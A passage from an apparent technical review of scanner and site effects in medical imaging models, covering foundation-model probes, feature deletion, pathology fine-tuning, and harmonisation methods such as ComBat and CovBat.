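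The comparison also exposed a software error. In an earlier version of the data, the forest's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.726 in ordinary cross-validation, with all scanners in training, but only 0.171 with B2 left out. The researchers traced this to a program that had cropped some images in the wrong place, so 115 scans showed no liver and most of their measures were set to zero. On A and B1, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On B2, none of the 22 affected patients had it. After the researchers fixed the error, the AUC on B2 fell to 0.568 with all scanners in training and rose to 0.519 with B2 left out.

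The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the scanner from the features each model used. They also tried changing the deep network, for example by penalising it during training if its features revealed the scanner.

| Model | AUC for recognising the scanner | C index on unseen scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.935 | 0.646 |
| Deep network penalised for revealing the scanner | 0.857 | 0.640 |
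| Deep network with random changes to brightness and blur | 0.928 | 0.609 |
| Deep network with three types of image | 0.882 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.561 |
| Logistic regression after ComBat | 0.999 | 0.643 |

Making the scanner harder to recognise did not improve staging. The last model staged about as well as the deep network, even though the scanner could be identified almost perfectly from that model's measures. Across 13 combinations of features and models, the rank correlation between the scanner-identification and staging scores was −0.37 (p = 0.21).

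This is good evidence that recognisability is a poor guide to how well a model will transfer, but it does not show that the two are unrelated. Nine of the 13 recognition scores were above 0.99, so there was little variation in which to find a correlation, and with only 13 points a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant. The correlation was also negative, as one would expect if scanner traces did some harm. All the data came from three scanners, and the researchers had used B2 to check earlier versions of both models, so B2 wasn't entirely new data.

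### Outlining a lesion instead of predicting a diagnosis

Site effects may matter less when a model has to outline something visible. TriALS is a competition in which teams write programs to outline liver lesions on CT scans. In *TriALS*, Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) compared the competition's 2025 results at three hospitals: Ain Shams in Cairo, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanfang in Guangzhou. Nanfang had supplied no training data. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size, so a perfect match scores 1.

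| | Ain Shams | Sun Yat-sen | Nanfang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients | 28 | 17 | 25 |
| Median pixel width (mm) | 0.839 | 0.768 | 0.691 |
| Median slices per scan | 610 | 426 | 226 |
| Median Dice, with contrast dye | 0.620 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Median Dice, without dye | 0.294 | 0.460 | 0.511 |

Scan settings differed significantly between hospitals in eight of nine comparisons, but none of the Dice differences were significant on scans taken with a contrast dye, which makes lesions easier to see. Elbatel and colleagues suggest that current methods are reasonably robust to differences in settings on these scans.

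Outlining lesions might be less vulnerable to site effects than diagnosis. Every patient in TriALS had at least one lesion, and recognising the hospital doesn't reveal where in the liver a lesion is. The program also learns from thousands of labelled voxels in each scan, whereas a diagnosis provides only one label.

The Dice coefficient also changes little when a scanner shifts borders by a small, consistent amount. If a scanner moved the border of a lesion with a 10 mm radius outward by 0.1 mm, the measured volume would grow by 3%, but the Dice coefficient would still be 0.985. A program can therefore outline structures well on every scanner and still produce volumes that can be used to identify the scanner.

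Without the dye, lesions are much fainter, and the programs did significantly worse at Ain Shams than at Nanfang (p = 0.004). This could be another case of the scanner having more effect when the signal is weak. However, 64% of the lesions at Ain Shams were smaller than a cubic centimetre, and small lesions are hard to find on any scanner.

The lack of significant differences on scans with dye is weak evidence against a site effect, because Elbatel and colleagues compared one average score per team, with only seven teams. Scores varied far more between teams than between hospitals, ranging from 0.280 to 0.791 at Ain Shams alone, and the test did not account for the same teams competing at every hospital. Elbatel and colleagues call such results inconclusive. Six of the seven programs scored higher at Ain Shams, which supplied 60 of the 80 training patients, than at Sun Yat-sen, which supplied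 the other 20. With so few teams, that could be a modest site effect or chance.

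## What large pretrained models retain about the scanner

A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can rarely train a good deep network from scratch. Many researchers therefore start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. *Foundation models for brain imaging*, a systematic review, covered 143 such models up to January 2026. If these models carry traces of the scanner, any classifier built on them could use those traces as a shortcut.

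### Pretrained models, frozen outputs and probes

Developers can often pretrain a network without diagnoses, either by hiding part of a scan and training the network to fill it in, or by training it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same scan. One example is BrainIAC, which its developers trained and validated on nearly 49,000 brain MRI scans, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*. Such a network turns each scan into a list of several hundred numbers, called features.

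The simplest way to use a pretrained network is to freeze its weights and train only a small classifier on its features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, pretrained a model on about 6.6 million image slices from 20 datasets, then updated as little as 0.6% of its parameters for a new task. They report that the frozen features work for a range of clinical tasks, but a model that does well on many tasks can still do badly at a new hospital.

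A small classifier trained on a pretrained model's features can serve as a probe. If it predicts the site accurately, the features contain information about the site, but this doesn't show how that information got there, or whether a classifier trained on the same features to diagnose a disease would use it.

### Two controls that change the meaning of a probe

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, by the independent researcher Saman Rahbar, compares three copies of SwinUNETR, a network for outlining structures in scans. One copy was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, another was pretrained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Rahbar ran T1-weighted scans of 546 people from six ABIDE sites through each copy and averaged the output over the whole image. He then trained a logistic regression to predict the site from these averages, using 70%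 of the people for training and the other 30% for testing, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

The score is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

(balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of classes. With six sites, a balanced accuracy of 96% gives a score of 0.95. The table shows results for the last of the network's five stages, along with a repeat on six other sites from ABIDE's second release.

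| Input to the probe | Site, first release | Site, second release |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained copy | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Raw image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 | not tested |

The site information was in the scans before any training. The untrained copy of the brain model shows that pretraining wasn't necessary for the score of 0.95, and the shrunken image shows that the probe didn't need a network at all. Untrained networks of two other designs also scored above 0.9 on average.

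A random network retains useful information because each of its filters still responds to some mixture of brightness and edges. If one site's scans are brighter or blurrier than another's, most of these responses will differ between the sites. The last stage outputs 768 averages of these responses, which the probe can use to tell the sites apart.

Each voxel in the shrunken image is about 14 mm wide, several times the thickness of the cortex, so the image can retain only broad patterns of brightness and the size and position of the head. Rahbar had not removed the skull, evened out the brightness or aligned the heads, so part of the 0.95 may come from differences that these standard steps would reduce. The steps probably wouldn't remove those differences entirely, since Glocker and colleagues could still tell two studies apart after much more careful preparation.

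The same shrunken image scored only 0.33 for sex, a balanced accuracy of about 67%, and 0.07 for age, meaning the probe explained 7% of the variation in age. Rahbar ran the raw-image probes on one split of 331 people, so these scores are less precise than the others. The networks did somewhat better on sex and age, but no score for age, sex or autism exceeded 0.41 on the first release at any stage. Age was easiest to predict from the middle of the network and much harder from the last stage, where the site was easiest to predict. Users most often take features from the deepest layers, which may be the wrong choice if they want information about anatomy.

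Rahbar also looked for any stage at which pretraining improved the prediction of age, sex or autism. A pretrained copy led the untrained one by at least 0.05 in one of 30 comparisons, and the untrained copy led by that much in nine. With only one split of the data, pretraining would have appeared to win five comparisons. Rahbar acknowledges that the test could have missed a real benefit because every copy predicted these targets weakly. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural MRI Foundation Models* likewise found that untrained networks matched or beat FreeSurfer measures in several cases, although some pretrained models did better than FreeSurfer on particular tasks.

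The two controls show where the site information came from, but not whether it reflects differences between the scanners or between the people scanned. After Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, the site scores kept at least 95% of their value. Head movement and other unrecorded differences between the people could still contribute to those scores.

### Whether a diagnosis uses the site

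Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, probed two functional MRI models, BrainLM and SwiFT, for site and diagnosis. They used the ADHD-200 and ABIDE collections and FBIRN, a schizophrenia study with a common scanning protocol. The last column below gives site-only accuracy, calculated from their counts of patients and controls with the earlier formula.

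| Collection | Model | Site correct | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis from site alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 94.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| ADHD-200 | SwiFT | 89.5% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| ABIDE | BrainLM | 70.9% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| ABIDE | SwiFT | 87.7% | 48.2% | 55.2% |
| FBIRN | BrainLM | 56.7% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| FBIRN | SwiFT | 49.5% | 64.9% | 51.7% |

A classifier could match BrainLM's 66.7% for ADHD using the site alone, so that score is no evidence that the features contain signs of ADHD. SwiFT's 71.1% is only slightly higher, on a test set of about 230 people. The FBIRN result is more encouraging, because SwiFT's features correctly classified 65% of people as schizophrenia patients or controls. Site information could hardly have helped there, since patients and controls were almost equally common at every site. In ABIDE, SwiFT's features could be used to identify the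 site for 88% of people but were no use for diagnosing autism.

Site was easy to identify from the features in all three collections, but it could have helped much with diagnosis only in ADHD-200. When Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to the ADHD-200 features, SwiFT's accuracy for site fell from 89.5% to 25.4%. Its accuracy for diagnosis fell from 71.1% to 61.0%, below the 64% it would get by calling everyone healthy. Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis as essentially unaffected, which is right for BrainLM but not for this SwiFT result. The drop in diagnostic accuracy suggests that SwiFT's classifier had relied partly on site, although ComBat may also have removed real signs of ADHD.

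Tao and colleagues also deliberately made site and diagnosis completely confounded, taking controls from one ADHD-200 site and patients from another. Classification using SwiFT's features was 100% accurate. The features also separated controls at the first site from controls at the second with 100% accuracy, so the perfect accuracy on diagnosis required no information about ADHD.

They conclude that the two models amplify site traces compared with ordinary functional connectivity. In FBIRN, a statistic comparing variation between groups with variation within them was 717 for site and 0.15 for diagnosis in BrainLM's features, and 1.7 for site and 12.5 for diagnosis in the connectivity measures. Pretraining may not be the cause of this difference. Connectivity measures are correlations, which aren't affected by the overall strength of a signal, but BrainLM starts from the signals themselves,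 and their strength can differ between scanners. Running the same probes on an untrained BrainLM and on its raw input would help separate these explanations.

Rahbar's results with functional connectivity show that an untrained network can't be assumed to keep most of the site information in its input. The raw connectivity scored 0.81 for site and 0.51 for age. After five random layers, those scores fell to 0.36 and zero. Untrained networks given anatomical scans, by contrast, had kept nearly all of the site information.

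### Deleting the site from frozen features

If the site is so easy to find in the features, an obvious remedy is to delete it. A linear classifier predicts the site from a weighted sum of the features, and those weights define a direction, w. For a direction of length 1, the program replaces a person's features x with

x − (w · x) w

Deleting the directions a classifier uses to identify the site sets its weighted sum of the features to zero for everyone, so it can no longer tell sites apart. A second classifier may still find the site along another direction, so the program repeats the process for several rounds, training a new classifier and deleting its directions each time.

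When Rahbar deleted site information, the site score at the last stage fell from 0.94 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at sites left out of training rose from 0.580 to 0.626, but the gain was not significant.

The result was very different for segmentation, in which a network labels each voxel by structure. Rahbar attached a decoder, the half of a segmentation network that turns features into a labelled image, and trained it on scans from two sites. The table gives the Dice overlap with the reference labels at four other sites.

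| Features given to the decoder | Dice |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.84 |
| Site directions deleted at the last stage | 0.84 |
| Site directions deleted at all five stages | 0.18 |
| The same number of random directions deleted | 0.83 |

Deleting the directions that reveal the site at the last stage made no difference, probably because the decoder also receives the output of the earlier stages. Deleting them at every stage ruined the segmentation. Dice for the hippocampus fell from 0.83 to 0.004, while Dice for the cortex was still 0.65. Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the directions that reveal the site must also carry information that the decoder uses to find anatomy.

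This overlap has a plausible physical explanation. A feature that measures the contrast between grey and white matter depends on both the scanner and the position of the border between the two tissues.

The anatomy may still have been recoverable, though, because Rahbar deleted the directions after training the decoder and didn't retrain it. Random directions may also carry less of the features' variation than site directions do, which would make them a weak control. Retraining the decoder on the altered features would show how much anatomical information remained.

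In the first row of the table, where the features still contained site information, a decoder trained at two sites worked well at four others. The reference labels came from SynthSeg, a program built to cope with differences between scanners, so the 0.84 measures agreement with SynthSeg rather than with human experts. The result is still good evidence that a model can keep site information without failing at a new site.

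### Why frozen features fail on a new dataset

Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, examined what goes wrong when frozen features fail. They tested eight sets of features on 4,167 scans from 17 public brain MRI datasets. Few disease labels are common to all the datasets, so they trained probes to recognise the type of scan: T1-weighted, T1-weighted with a contrast dye, T2-weighted (in which fluid is bright) or FLAIR (similar to T2-weighted, but with the fluid darkened). The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the eight sets and one control. Chance accuracy is 0.06 for identifying the dataset and 0.25 for identifying the scan type.

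| Features | Dataset | Scan type, within a dataset | Scan type, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 simple image statistics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| BrainIAC (brain MRI) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM (brain MRI) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D (CT and MRI of many organs) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO (CT, MRI and PET of many organs) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
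| 3DINO with random weights | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Within a dataset, probes could identify the scan type from every model's features, but they lost much of their accuracy on a dataset they had not seen. Probes identified the source dataset best from 3DINO's features, yet 3DINO also transferred best. The liver audit had similarly found that how recognisable the scanner was did not predict transfer well. The dataset was about equally identifiable from most of the models' features, so this comparison can't rule out that retaining information about the dataset does some harm.

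A dataset might also be shifted as a whole. Suppose T1 scans in dataset A average (0, 0) on two features, and T2 scans average (2, 0). If the averages in dataset B are (5, 5) and (7, 5), subtracting each dataset's mean makes the averages match. But if the averages in B are (0, 0) and (0, 2), the scan types differ along the first feature in A and the second in B. Subtraction won't help a classifier trained on A, because the feature it uses has the same average for both scan types in B.

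Luu and Tuchinov measured this disagreement with the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting each dataset's mean did not significantly improve recognition of scan type for any set of features. The cosine, however, correlated with accuracy on new datasets (rank correlation 0.60 over 110 pairs of features and datasets). They acknowledge that part of this correlation is built in, because the cosine uses the new dataset's labels. A version that used only the training datasets still ranked the models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, although that figure is based on 11 points.

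They then tried four ways of removing the dataset signal, including repeated deletion like Rahbar's. None significantly improved accuracy on new datasets in any of 32 combinations of method and features. One method, LEACE, deletes everything a linear classifier could use to identify the dataset. On the seven networks, it also reduced scan-type accuracy within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for random deletions.

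This agrees with Rahbar's finding that site and anatomy share directions, but Luu and Tuchinov explain the lack of benefit from deletion differently. Rahbar thought deletion had not helped predict sex or autism because the averaged features contained so little information about either. In Luu and Tuchinov's newer study, the features contained plenty of information about scan type, and deletion still did not help.

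Some of the damage from LEACE may be specific to these datasets. Six of the 17 contain only T1 scans and one contains only FLAIR, so dataset and scan type are partly correlated, and removing information about one necessarily removes some about the other. Scan type is also a setting of the machine, so it may be more closely tied to the scanner than a disease would be. Luu and Tuchinov repeated parts of the analysis with sex in place of scan type, which is closer to a clinical question. Accuracy on new datasets was only 0.51 to 0.69, against 0.50 by chance, and disagreement between directions again correlated with the failures, though more weakly. For the simple image statistics, aligning the datasets raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.65, so a whole-dataset shift caused part of that failure.

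The studies also differ on the effect of pretraining. Rahbar saw no benefit for the two SwinUNETR models, and Luu and Tuchinov found none for BrainIAC or BrainFM over an untrained network. But 3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat the untrained network on all ten held-out datasets that had more than one scan type. Pretraining also made the dataset easier to identify from 3DINO's features, with the score rising from 0.79 to 0.95. Rahbar's conclusion that pretraining adds no site information therefore holds for the models he tested but not for all models.

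Luu and Tuchinov suggest that variety in the pretraining data is what helps, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models of each kind. The method of rescaling brightness also mattered a good deal. Changing it raised the score of another model, MedicalNet, from 0.44 to 0.60 on new datasets and lowered 3DINO's from 0.72 to 0.62.

In a travelling-subject study, Navarro-González and colleagues scanned the same 20 people on eight scanners. Models trained with anatomical labels or people's ages produced stable features across the scanners, while models trained without labels, including BrainIAC, did not.

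Pooling more datasets does not necessarily solve the problem. In mammography, *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models Across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, 2025) found that combining datasets improved overall performance but left large differences between groups of patients, such as those with very dense breasts. Luu and Tuchinov report that a 2026 follow-up by Germani's group, *When multi-institutional dataset aggregation masks shortcut-like behavior*, found that classifiers trained on ten pooled datasets failed in different ways on different datasets. Both groups found failures that a pooled score can hide. Germani's group links them to shortcuts, whereas Luu and Tuchinov showed that features can also fail when the label's numerical meaning differs between datasets. A single classifier could have both problems.

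### The same tissue on seven scanners

Pathologists can scan one glass slide on several scanners, which makes it easier to isolate the scanner's effect. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used PLISM, a public dataset of consecutive slices of the same tissue samples, stained in 13 ways and digitised on seven scanners. Each of 16,278 image tiles therefore exists in 91 matched versions. Versions that differ only in scanner show exactly the same tissue, but versions with different stains come from different slices.

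Filiot and colleagues plotted the features of one model, H-Optimus-0, for 225 colorectal cancer tiles with a single stain. The tiles formed a cloud of much the same shape on every scanner, but its position differed between scanners. Changing the scanner seemed to add roughly the same offset to every tile's features. If the offset were exactly the same for every tile, subtracting it would correct the features.

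Subtracting the average did not help with scan type in Luu and Tuchinov's brain datasets. The two findings are compatible because the PLISM versions differ only in how a laboratory stained and scanned the tissue, while the brain datasets differ in patients, diseases, scanners and processing. The plot also shows only the two largest patterns of variation, so it could hide differences that no single offset would fix. Filiot and colleagues argue that simple corrections to the features would be only partly effective, but they did not test one on these tiles.

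Their own remedy was fine-tuning, which changes the pretrained model's weights. They fine-tuned ten pathology models without diagnostic labels, then tested them on PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. Its robustness index measures whether images with the most similar features tend to share the same biology or the same hospital. A higher value means that biology dominates.

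After fine-tuning, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and it rose for all ten models. One model, Phikon-v2, improved from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its features for lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres grouped by centre, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. Three centres that used the same scanner model fell into a single group, which suggests that the scanner mattered more than the patients. After fine-tuning, the features grouped by the presence of cancer instead of by centre, even though the fine-tuning data included none of these centres.

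Fine-tuning also changed more than the model's final layers. One test used 480 tissue samples scanned on five machines and measured how well H-Optimus-0 matched a piece of tissue to the same piece in another scanner's images, among neighbouring pieces that looked almost identical. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and let it reach a given level of accuracy about eight layers earlier.

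Unlike Rahbar's deletions, fine-tuning did not damage the features for other tasks. Retraining lets a network rearrange its features instead of losing everything that lies along a deleted direction. The paper's abstract reports a 43% gain in performance, but that figure comes from the models' rankings. The average score on 63 tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose modestly from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100.

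Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index doesn't measure whether a diagnostic model keeps its accuracy in a new laboratory. De Jong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that hospital traces affect predictions. All ten pathology models they tested strongly reflected the medical centre an image came from, and classifiers tended to confuse the images they got wrong with similar-looking images of other tissue from the same centre.

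## Statistical correction of site effects and what it removes

Most brain studies work with a table of derived measures, which researchers usually correct before they train a classifier. A correction estimates how far each site has shifted each measure and undoes the shift. But a site's average also depends on whom the site recruited, so a correction can easily remove real differences between people.

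### Z-scores and regression

The simplest correction is to convert each measure to a z-score within its site:

corrected value = (measured value − site average) / site standard deviation

Z-scoring within each site gives every site an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any shift that a scanner adds to everyone's measurements, but it also removes every real difference between the sites' averages. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners. One scans 30-year-olds, whose cortex averages 2.60 mm, and the other scans 70-year-olds, whose cortex averages 2.40 mm. After z-scoring, a typical person at either hospital has a value of 0, so the data no longer show the effect of 40 years of ageing.

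Regression can avoid this by including age and sex in the equation:

measure = overall average + effect of age and sex + site shift + noise

The researcher subtracts only the site shift. The regression estimates that shift by comparing people of similar age and sex at different sites, which works well if the sites' age ranges overlap. If they don't, as at the two hospitals above, it has to extrapolate from how the measurements change with age within each site. Bayer and colleagues warn that the estimates then become unstable, so the correction may remove too much or too little. Regression also doesn't correct for a scanner that makes measurements more variable, because it adjusts only the averages.

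### ComBat

ComBat adds a term for each site's spread. For one measure at one site, the model is

measure = α + βx + γ + δε

Here α is the overall mean and βx is the effect of the covariates the researcher wants to keep, such as age and sex. The site adds a shift, γ, and multiplies the person's own deviation, ε, by δ. To correct a value, ComBat removes the two site terms and puts the rest back:

corrected value = (measure − α − βx − γ) / δ + α + βx

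For example, a scan might measure a person's cortex as 2.72 mm thick. The overall mean is 2.50 mm, and the person's age and sex lower the expected thickness by 0.05 mm, to 2.45 mm. The site's scanner adds 0.10 mm, so a typical person of this age and sex would measure 2.55 mm there. This person's measurement is 0.17 mm above that. The site's measurements are also 1.2 times as spread out as they should be, so ComBat divides 0.17 by 1.2 to get 0.14. Adding this to 2.45 gives a corrected thickness of 2.59 mm.

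A small site's shift is hard to estimate, since a few people with unusually thick cortex can look like a scanner effect. ComBat therefore uses the other measures from the same site as a guide, a technique called empirical Bayes. Radua, Vieta and colleagues (2020), in *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences with the ComBat batch*, explain why this is reasonable: a machine with better contrast may have it across the whole brain, so its effects on different regions probably have something in common. With n people at the site, the estimate for one region is

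γ* = (n × τ² × γ̂ + δ² × γ̄) / (n × τ² + δ²)

where γ̂ is the region's raw shift, γ̄ is the average shift over all regions at that site, and τ² is the variance of the shifts between regions. Suppose a region's raw shift is 0.8 standard deviations, the site's average shift is 0.2, τ is 0.2 and δ is 1. With 10 people, ComBat corrects by only 0.37, because it treats most of the excess as chance. With 250 people it corrects by 0.75. If the shifts vary widely between regions, τ² is large and ComBat relies more on each region's own data. That matters because Medawar and colleagues found shifts in opposite directions on a single pair of scanners.

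ComBat needs at least two measures to do this. Bayer and colleagues say that samples of fewer than about 20 people may give unreliable estimates. They also recommend correcting thicknesses and volumes separately because the units differ so much, but this may matter little, since Radua and colleagues got nearly identical results either way with data from 33 sites.

### How much of the study's identity remained

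Wachinger and colleagues tested these methods on their pool of 17 studies. They corrected the brain volumes of healthy people and trained a random forest to identify each person's study. They also checked whether the volumes of the ventricles and the hippocampus still correlated with age, since the ventricles expand and the hippocampus shrinks as people get older.

| Correction | Study identified correctly | Correlation with age |
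|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | original |
| Z-scores by site | 43% | almost gone |
| Regression on site only | 54% | almost gone |
| ComBat, site only | 42% | almost gone |
| ComBat, keeping age and sex | 50% | changed by 0.04 |
| The same, also removing a principal component | 45% | stronger |

Z-scoring and site-only ComBat made it hardest to identify which study a scan came from, but only by removing the age-related differences that distinguish a study of children from a study of pensioners. Preserving the effects of age and sex raised the accuracy of identifying the study to 50%, partly because age itself helps identify the study. Wachinger and colleagues therefore compare the results with the 37.9% accuracy of a random forest given only age and sex, and accuracy stayed above that level with every correction method.

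Z-scoring gave every site the same average and spread and left little age information, yet the forest still identified the study for 43% of people, compared with 8% by chance. The forest must have used something other than averages and spreads.

The last row of the table shows Wachinger and colleagues' own extension of ComBat. Along with the site terms, it removes the first principal component, which is the main pattern of variation across all the brain measures. Geneticists use the same technique to adjust for unknown differences in ancestry. The extension lowered the accuracy to 45%, and the correlations with age rose to 0.62 for the ventricles and −0.38 for the hippocampus. But a pattern that runs through the whole brain may well be biological. They acknowledge that their approach suits only the study of processes that affect a few structures, so it would be a poor choice for a disease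 that thins the entire cortex.

The best version of ComBat left accuracy at about 50% when it corrected for the study, compared with 45% when it corrected for the individual site. A study such as ADNI has dozens of sites, and a single correction for all of them leaves the differences between them in place. Adding the scanner's manufacturer and field strength to the site-level correction made almost no difference, probably because they rarely vary within a site.

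### Measures that vary together

Two sites can have identical averages and spreads for every measure and still be distinguishable. Suppose frontal and parietal thickness have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at each site, but their correlation is 0.8 at site A and 0.2 at site B. The variance of the difference between the two thicknesses is 2 × (1 − r), which is 0.4 at A and 1.6 at B. A person whose frontal and parietal thicknesses differ a lot is therefore more likely to come from B. A classifier that used only the size of this difference would be right for about 66% of people. With 62 regions, a classifier could use 1,891 such pairs.

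Scanners can produce such differences in several ways. For example, a noisier scanner adds random error to the measurements of each region, which weakens the measured correlations between regions.

Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, developed an extension of ComBat, called CovBat, to deal with this. It works in four steps:

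1. Run ComBat, then subtract the effects of the covariates so that only individual deviations remain.
2. Find the principal components of these deviations across all sites. With two equally variable measures, the components are their sum and their difference.
3. Adjust each site's scores on the main components so that they have the same average and spread as the scores in the whole pool.
4. Convert the scores back into brain measures and add the covariate effects again.

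In the two-region example, if the sites are the same size, the difference ends up with a variance of 1.0 and the sum with a variance of 3.0 at both sites, so the correlation between the regions is 0.5 at each.

Chen and colleagues tested CovBat on 62 cortical thickness measurements from each of 505 people at 64 ADNI sites. Siemens machines had scanned 213 of these people. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers trained a random forest on data from half of the people and tested it on data from the other half. The table gives the median AUCs.

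| Target | Uncorrected | ComBat | CovBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens scanner or another make | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Male or female | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

ComBat removed much of the information about the manufacturer, and CovBat removed nearly all that a random forest could find. Neither made disease or sex harder to recognise. But both methods used each person's diagnosis and sex as covariates whose effects should be preserved, so the small gains in the last two rows may come partly from data leakage.

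An AUC of 0.46 is slightly worse than guessing, probably because Chen and colleagues corrected all the data together before splitting it into training and test halves. If the correction makes the averages match across the whole group, then when Siemens scans in the training half have above-average values by chance, those in the test half must have below-average values. The forest then learns a rule that is backwards for the test half. Chen and colleagues report that the results largely held when they fitted CovBat on only part of the data, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.66.

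The ADNI test was also easier than identifying a site, because it involved predicting only the scanner's manufacturer. CovBat estimates how measures vary together at each site, which requires data from many people. In simulations with 25 people per site and at least 48 measures, CovBat sometimes made sites easier to recognise. The largest site in the ADNI sample had 23 people.

### Checking the correction on people scanned twice

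Nobody knows how much of the difference between sites a correction should remove from patient data, but when the same people (travelling subjects) are scanned on two machines, their corrected measurements should agree. Richter and colleagues, who had found no significant scanner effect on anatomy among matched Siemens scanners, used 73 volunteers to test three versions of ComBat.

Diffusion MRI had marked scanner effects. ComBat removed every significant effect except in cerebral white matter, where a modest one remained (0.36 standard deviations).

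The anatomical results are more worrying. Seventeen people had a first scan and, typically about five years later, two follow-up scans, one on the original machine and one on a different one. Richter and colleagues treated the yearly change measured on the original machine as the truth and tested how well the other machine reproduced it. Agreement was good for most regions without correction, and ComBat made it slightly worse. For the ventricles, standard ComBat increased the disagreement between machines by 3 percentage points.

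A correction can obscure true changes because it has to estimate the shift from noisy data. If people's thickness has a standard deviation of 0.15 mm, the average of 20 people is uncertain by about 0.03 mm. Correcting a scanner that has no shift can then introduce an error of about that size. Empirical Bayes reduces the error by pulling the estimate towards the site's average shift across regions, and the version of ComBat without it obscured the true changes most. The ventricles may be a special case. They contain fluid, so a scanner may affect their measured volume differently from that of the surrounding tissue, which would make the tissue regions a poor basis for estimating their shift. With only 17 people, the size of the harm is uncertain, but the finding is a good reason not to correct matched scanners routinely.

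Researchers can also use data from travelling subjects to correct for site effects. Yamashita and colleagues and Maikusa and colleagues both found that such corrections removed more measurement bias than ComBat did. Most existing datasets include no travelling subjects, leaving ComBat and related methods as the options.

### Variants and alternatives

ComBat normally fits a straight line to the relationship between age and a measure. Many brain volumes rise in childhood and fall later, so a line fitted to people aged 10 to 80 may predict that children have the largest volumes. ComBat would then treat the shortfall at a children's hospital as a scanner effect and inflate every child's measurements. ComBat-GAM, which Pomponio and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a smooth curve instead. According to Bayer and colleagues, it recovered differently shaped age curves in many brain regions and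 worked better in simulations when the sites' age ranges overlapped. A smooth curve still can't separate the effects of age and scanner if one site scans only children and no other site scans any.

A normative model leaves the measurements as they are and calculates how unusual each one is for a person's age and scanner. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for Multi-Site Normative Modeling of Neuroimaging Data* (Kia, Huijsdens and colleagues, 2020) fitted such a model to cortical thickness in 7,499 scans from 33 scanners. Each scanner had its own line relating thickness to age, but the model assumed that the lines were related, so the estimates for scanners with few scans also drew on data from the others. When Kia and colleagues instead fitted one line to all the scans, a classifier could identify the scanner from people's deviations from that line with 71% balanced accuracy. Its accuracy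 fell to chance with both the hierarchical model and ComBat, but the hierarchical model predicted thickness more accurately than ComBat.

Kia and colleagues overstate their model's advantage when they argue that it preserves all the variation in the data, whereas ComBat preserves only what the researcher lists. If the healthy volunteers at one site have thicker cortex because of an unrecorded difference in upbringing, that site's line will absorb the difference, and the volunteers' deviations won't show it. The model's real advantage is that the researchers fitted the lines only to healthy people, so a site with many patients doesn't have the average effect of their disease removed as if it were a scanner effect, even if the patients belong to subtypes nobody has identified yet.

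Adversarial unlearning corrects a neural network during training. One part of the network turns the scan into features, a second uses them to predict the outcome, and a third tries to predict the site. The third part learns to recognise the site while the first learns to prevent it, by minimising

error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in predicting the site

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the site. Bayer and colleagues describe a version by Dinsdale and colleagues (2021) that predicts age from brain scans and uses several such opponents to hide site and sex at once. They warn that adversarial methods tend to overcorrect when the people at different sites also differ. If one scanner was used only for older people, a network can't fully hide the scanner without also hiding age. Hiding the scanner also doesn't guarantee better predictions, as the audit of liver fibrosis models showed.

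The newest of these methods, Tensor-ComBat, estimates each scanner's effect as a smooth map of the brain. ComBat treats regions as interchangeable, although a scanner that distorts one point will probably distort its neighbours in a similar way. Reinhardt and colleagues, who described Tensor-ComBat in April 2026, divided the image into a grid of 30 × 30 × 30 points and built each map from a few simple patterns. Each pattern is the product of three profiles, one along each direction of the grid, so it needs 90 numbers instead of 27,000.

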